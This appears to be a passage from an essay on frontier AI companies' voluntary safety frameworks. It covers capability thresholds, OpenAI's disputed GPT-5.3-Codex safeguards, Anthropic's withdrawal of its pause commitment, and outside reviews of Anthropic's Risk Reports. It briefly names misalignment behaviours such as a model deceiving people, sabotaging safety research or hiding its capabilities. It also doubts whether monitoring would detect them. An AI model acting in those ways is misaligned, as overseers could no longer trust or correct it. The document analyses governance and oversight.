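Safety frameworks are more clearly the companies' own work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Twenty companies had promised to publish one. All 12 describe safeguards for models in use, but only nine set capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards), and eight give conditions for halting development.

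The thresholds are far more specific than a promise to build safe models. Many name the danger, the kind of person the model might help and the kind of help that matters. They usually leave open how much help is too much:

| Framework | What it specifies | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them | Whether the model helps "significantly" |
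| OpenAI | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Whether the help is "meaningful" |
| Google DeepMind | Helping people with low to medium resources in set scenarios | Whether the additional harm is "severe" |
| Meta | Scenarios such as small, unskilled groups carrying out complex laboratory work | Whether the model would "uniquely" enable them |
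| xAI | Numerical thresholds and metrics | Whether to apply them, since xAI only says it "may" |

Two companies could therefore run the same tests on the same model, get the same results and classify it differently. They would then also have to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized".

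Microsoft defends thresholds without numbers by saying they offer "important flexibility" while experts are still learning how to assess frontier risks. Schuett and colleagues used a similar argument for keeping legislation abstract. The argument is weaker for a company's own framework, because a company can replace a badly chosen number in weeks, while a legislature may take years. A company also has a self-interested reason to avoid numbers, because outsiders can more easily tell when it has exceeded a numerical threshold.

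xAI and Magic, a company that develops coding models, do rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. This shows that numbers are possible but not that they are good ones, since a model's score on a convenient test may reveal little about how dangerous it is.

Outside rules now push companies in different directions. Signatories to the EU's code agree to define measurable levels of risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but they must then follow what they wrote, so ambiguity in a company's document makes its legal duties unclear.

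### Which safeguards did OpenAI promise?

That problem arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, described it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The report added that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

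The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. It interpreted a High rating in cybersecurity as also requiring protection against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

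OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report, where it had said the additional safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help.

The disagreement is over whether one condition triggers the safeguards or two. If a High rating is enough, a developer that rates a model High and omits the safeguards has broken its promise. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, the developer has broken its promise only if the model meets that condition too. According to the safety report, GPT-5.3-Codex can take on "long-running tasks", but users can steer it while it works, so this description does not settle how autonomous it is.

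The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under the heading "Evading the rules" and argues that companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with a release. OpenAI chose the High rating without firm proof that the model deserved it, which counts against so harsh a judgment, because a company determined to avoid safeguards could have waited for the proof. But OpenAI published its clarification along with the model, when it had the most to gain from the narrower reading. The clarification would have been more convincing months earlier, before anyone knew which model it would affect.

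The watchdog's accusation is not a legal finding. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and a court hearing such a case would have to decide whose reading to accept. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Treating safety frameworks the same way would give developers a strong reason to write clearly, while accepting any reasonable reading a developer offered would let developers protect themselves with vague wording. SB 53's fines are so small that the publicity was probably a greater threat to OpenAI.

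### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the same month, Anthropic openly changed its own commitment, a 2023 safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards in time, it was supposed to pause. PC Gamer quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

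Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The new policy centers on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. It also provides for outside experts to review reports, lists separate recommendations for the whole industry, and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A shortage of safeguards was previously meant to stop the work, but Anthropic now has to explain its decision instead. This makes the policy less restrictive but more open about the company's reasoning.

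In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also had a competitive reason, which the magazine put bluntly in its headline: a pause was "basically pointless" if everybody else carried on.

The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post accepts that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

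Critics thought this understated the change. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the new policy recalled Anthropic employees saying that the company might revise its commitments as it learned more, but never that the commitments depended on other companies. The critic argued that if the promise had been conditional, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had replaced firm limits with "reasonable-to-us arguments", but he preferred that it withdraw its commitments openly rather than break them silently later.

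Both accounts of the old policy could be accurate, because a company can reserve the right to change a promise and still lead people to rely on it. Such a promise restrains the company only to the extent that withdrawing it would damage the company's reputation.

The competitive argument has some force, since a company that is careful alone does badly in the two-company race. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so competition alone does not explain why it made the promise then and withdrew it in 2026. Competition may have intensified, or the promise may have become harder to keep as the models approached the thresholds. The second possibility is worse for voluntary standards, because it would mean a company is most likely to abandon a safeguard shortly before it would start to matter.

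The argument continued in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the revision among Anthropic's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin also criticised a separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic uses to meet legal duties such as those in SB 53. He called it weaker than the main policy and said it had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

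If Calvin is right, Anthropic promised less in the document a state can enforce than in the one it can't. That would be a sensible response to legal risk, but a law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, a problem the Illinois audits also raise.

Dario Amodei replied that both the revision and the compliance framework gave the company necessary flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is evidence that a company can restrain itself without a fixed rule, but it does not help an outsider predict when the company will do so again.

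### Can outsiders check "low" risk?

How well the new policy works depends largely on whether anyone outside Anthropic can test the company's arguments. In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the first report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document. Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the automated filters meant to catch chemical and biological misuse. The disclosure counts in the reports' favour, since outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap themselves, but it also shows that the company's own assessment can be wrong for a long time.

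In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), most of the case on misalignment consists of judgments about likelihood. Its contents page, for example, lists the claims that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that existing controls are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. The report does not define "low" risk by a single measurement that another laboratory could repeat.

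Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this part of the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

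That doubt about detection matters because a reader who sees only a "low" risk rating can't tell how often the assessment misses dangerous models. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an assessment rates 95% of the safe ones as low risk. If it also rates 60% of the dangerous ones as low risk, a model with that rating still has about a 6.6% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%. If it rates only 5% of the dangerous ones as low risk, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

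The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Access to the internal version was still useful, because examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

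A numerical threshold proved hard to check in a different way. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's July policy sets two conditions for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must plausibly be automation, not extra computing power.

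In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. There, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

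No one can reliably measure the difference between 1.97 and 2, yet it could determine whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic said in documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

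The number made the disagreement much clearer, though judgment was still needed. Outsiders could compare 1.97 with 2 and ask how Anthropic had measured its progress, whereas "low" gave them no comparable figure to dispute.

The company also controls the threshold and most of the evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the policy's fifth version in less than five months. The August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes. An update may correct a badly drawn threshold, but it also gives a company the chance to move a threshold it is approaching.

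METR had much more access for its wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That aim is reasonable, particularly if faster development is itself dangerous, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR as well as Anthropic. METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

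Outside review can also change a company's text. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's first report on automated research. The second accounted for changes that Anthropic planned to make and that METR expected to see in the public report. METR could therefore influence how Anthropic argued its case, but it had no power to stop a model.

### From promises to enforceable duties

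OpenAI and Anthropic were at the centre of these disputes, yet they had the two highest scores in the White House study. Critics can check more when a company publishes detailed promises and long reports, and they cannot accuse a developer of breaking a framework it never wrote. Counting alleged breaches would therefore make the most open companies look the worst. The disputes are also a poor guide to how often companies keep their promises, because critics seldom write about safeguards that companies applied as promised.

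The cases do show a weakness in flexible standards. Companies published frameworks, tested their models and gave reviewers access, though no law required most of this. But when a safeguard might have delayed their work, they could interpret the text narrowly or rewrite it without anyone else's consent, as OpenAI's reading and Anthropic's revision show.

The companies' record under their own commitments does not show how they would respond to a precise law. A large enough penalty could change their choice, as in the race model, and Anthropic's competitive argument for dropping the pause would not apply to a pause that every serious competitor had to observe. But the companies might follow the letter of the law and not its spirit, like the finance executives who used precise accounting rules to report aggressively. For example, they might tune a model to pass the named test.

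The White House commitments were both vague and unenforced. Either weakness can, in theory, lead companies to take too little care, so one cannot tell from the low scores which mattered more. The Joint Commitment that six companies signed in September 2026 will help a little to separate the two effects, because it now has exact dates but still has no penalties. SB 53 does roughly the reverse, attaching penalties to frameworks whose wording the companies choose.

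The deadline for reporting serious incidents is the closest thing in the United States to a precise and binding duty on AI developers. A company can meet it without delaying a model, so even a perfect record of reporting on time would be weak evidence of how the company would respond if its most valuable new model failed a required test.
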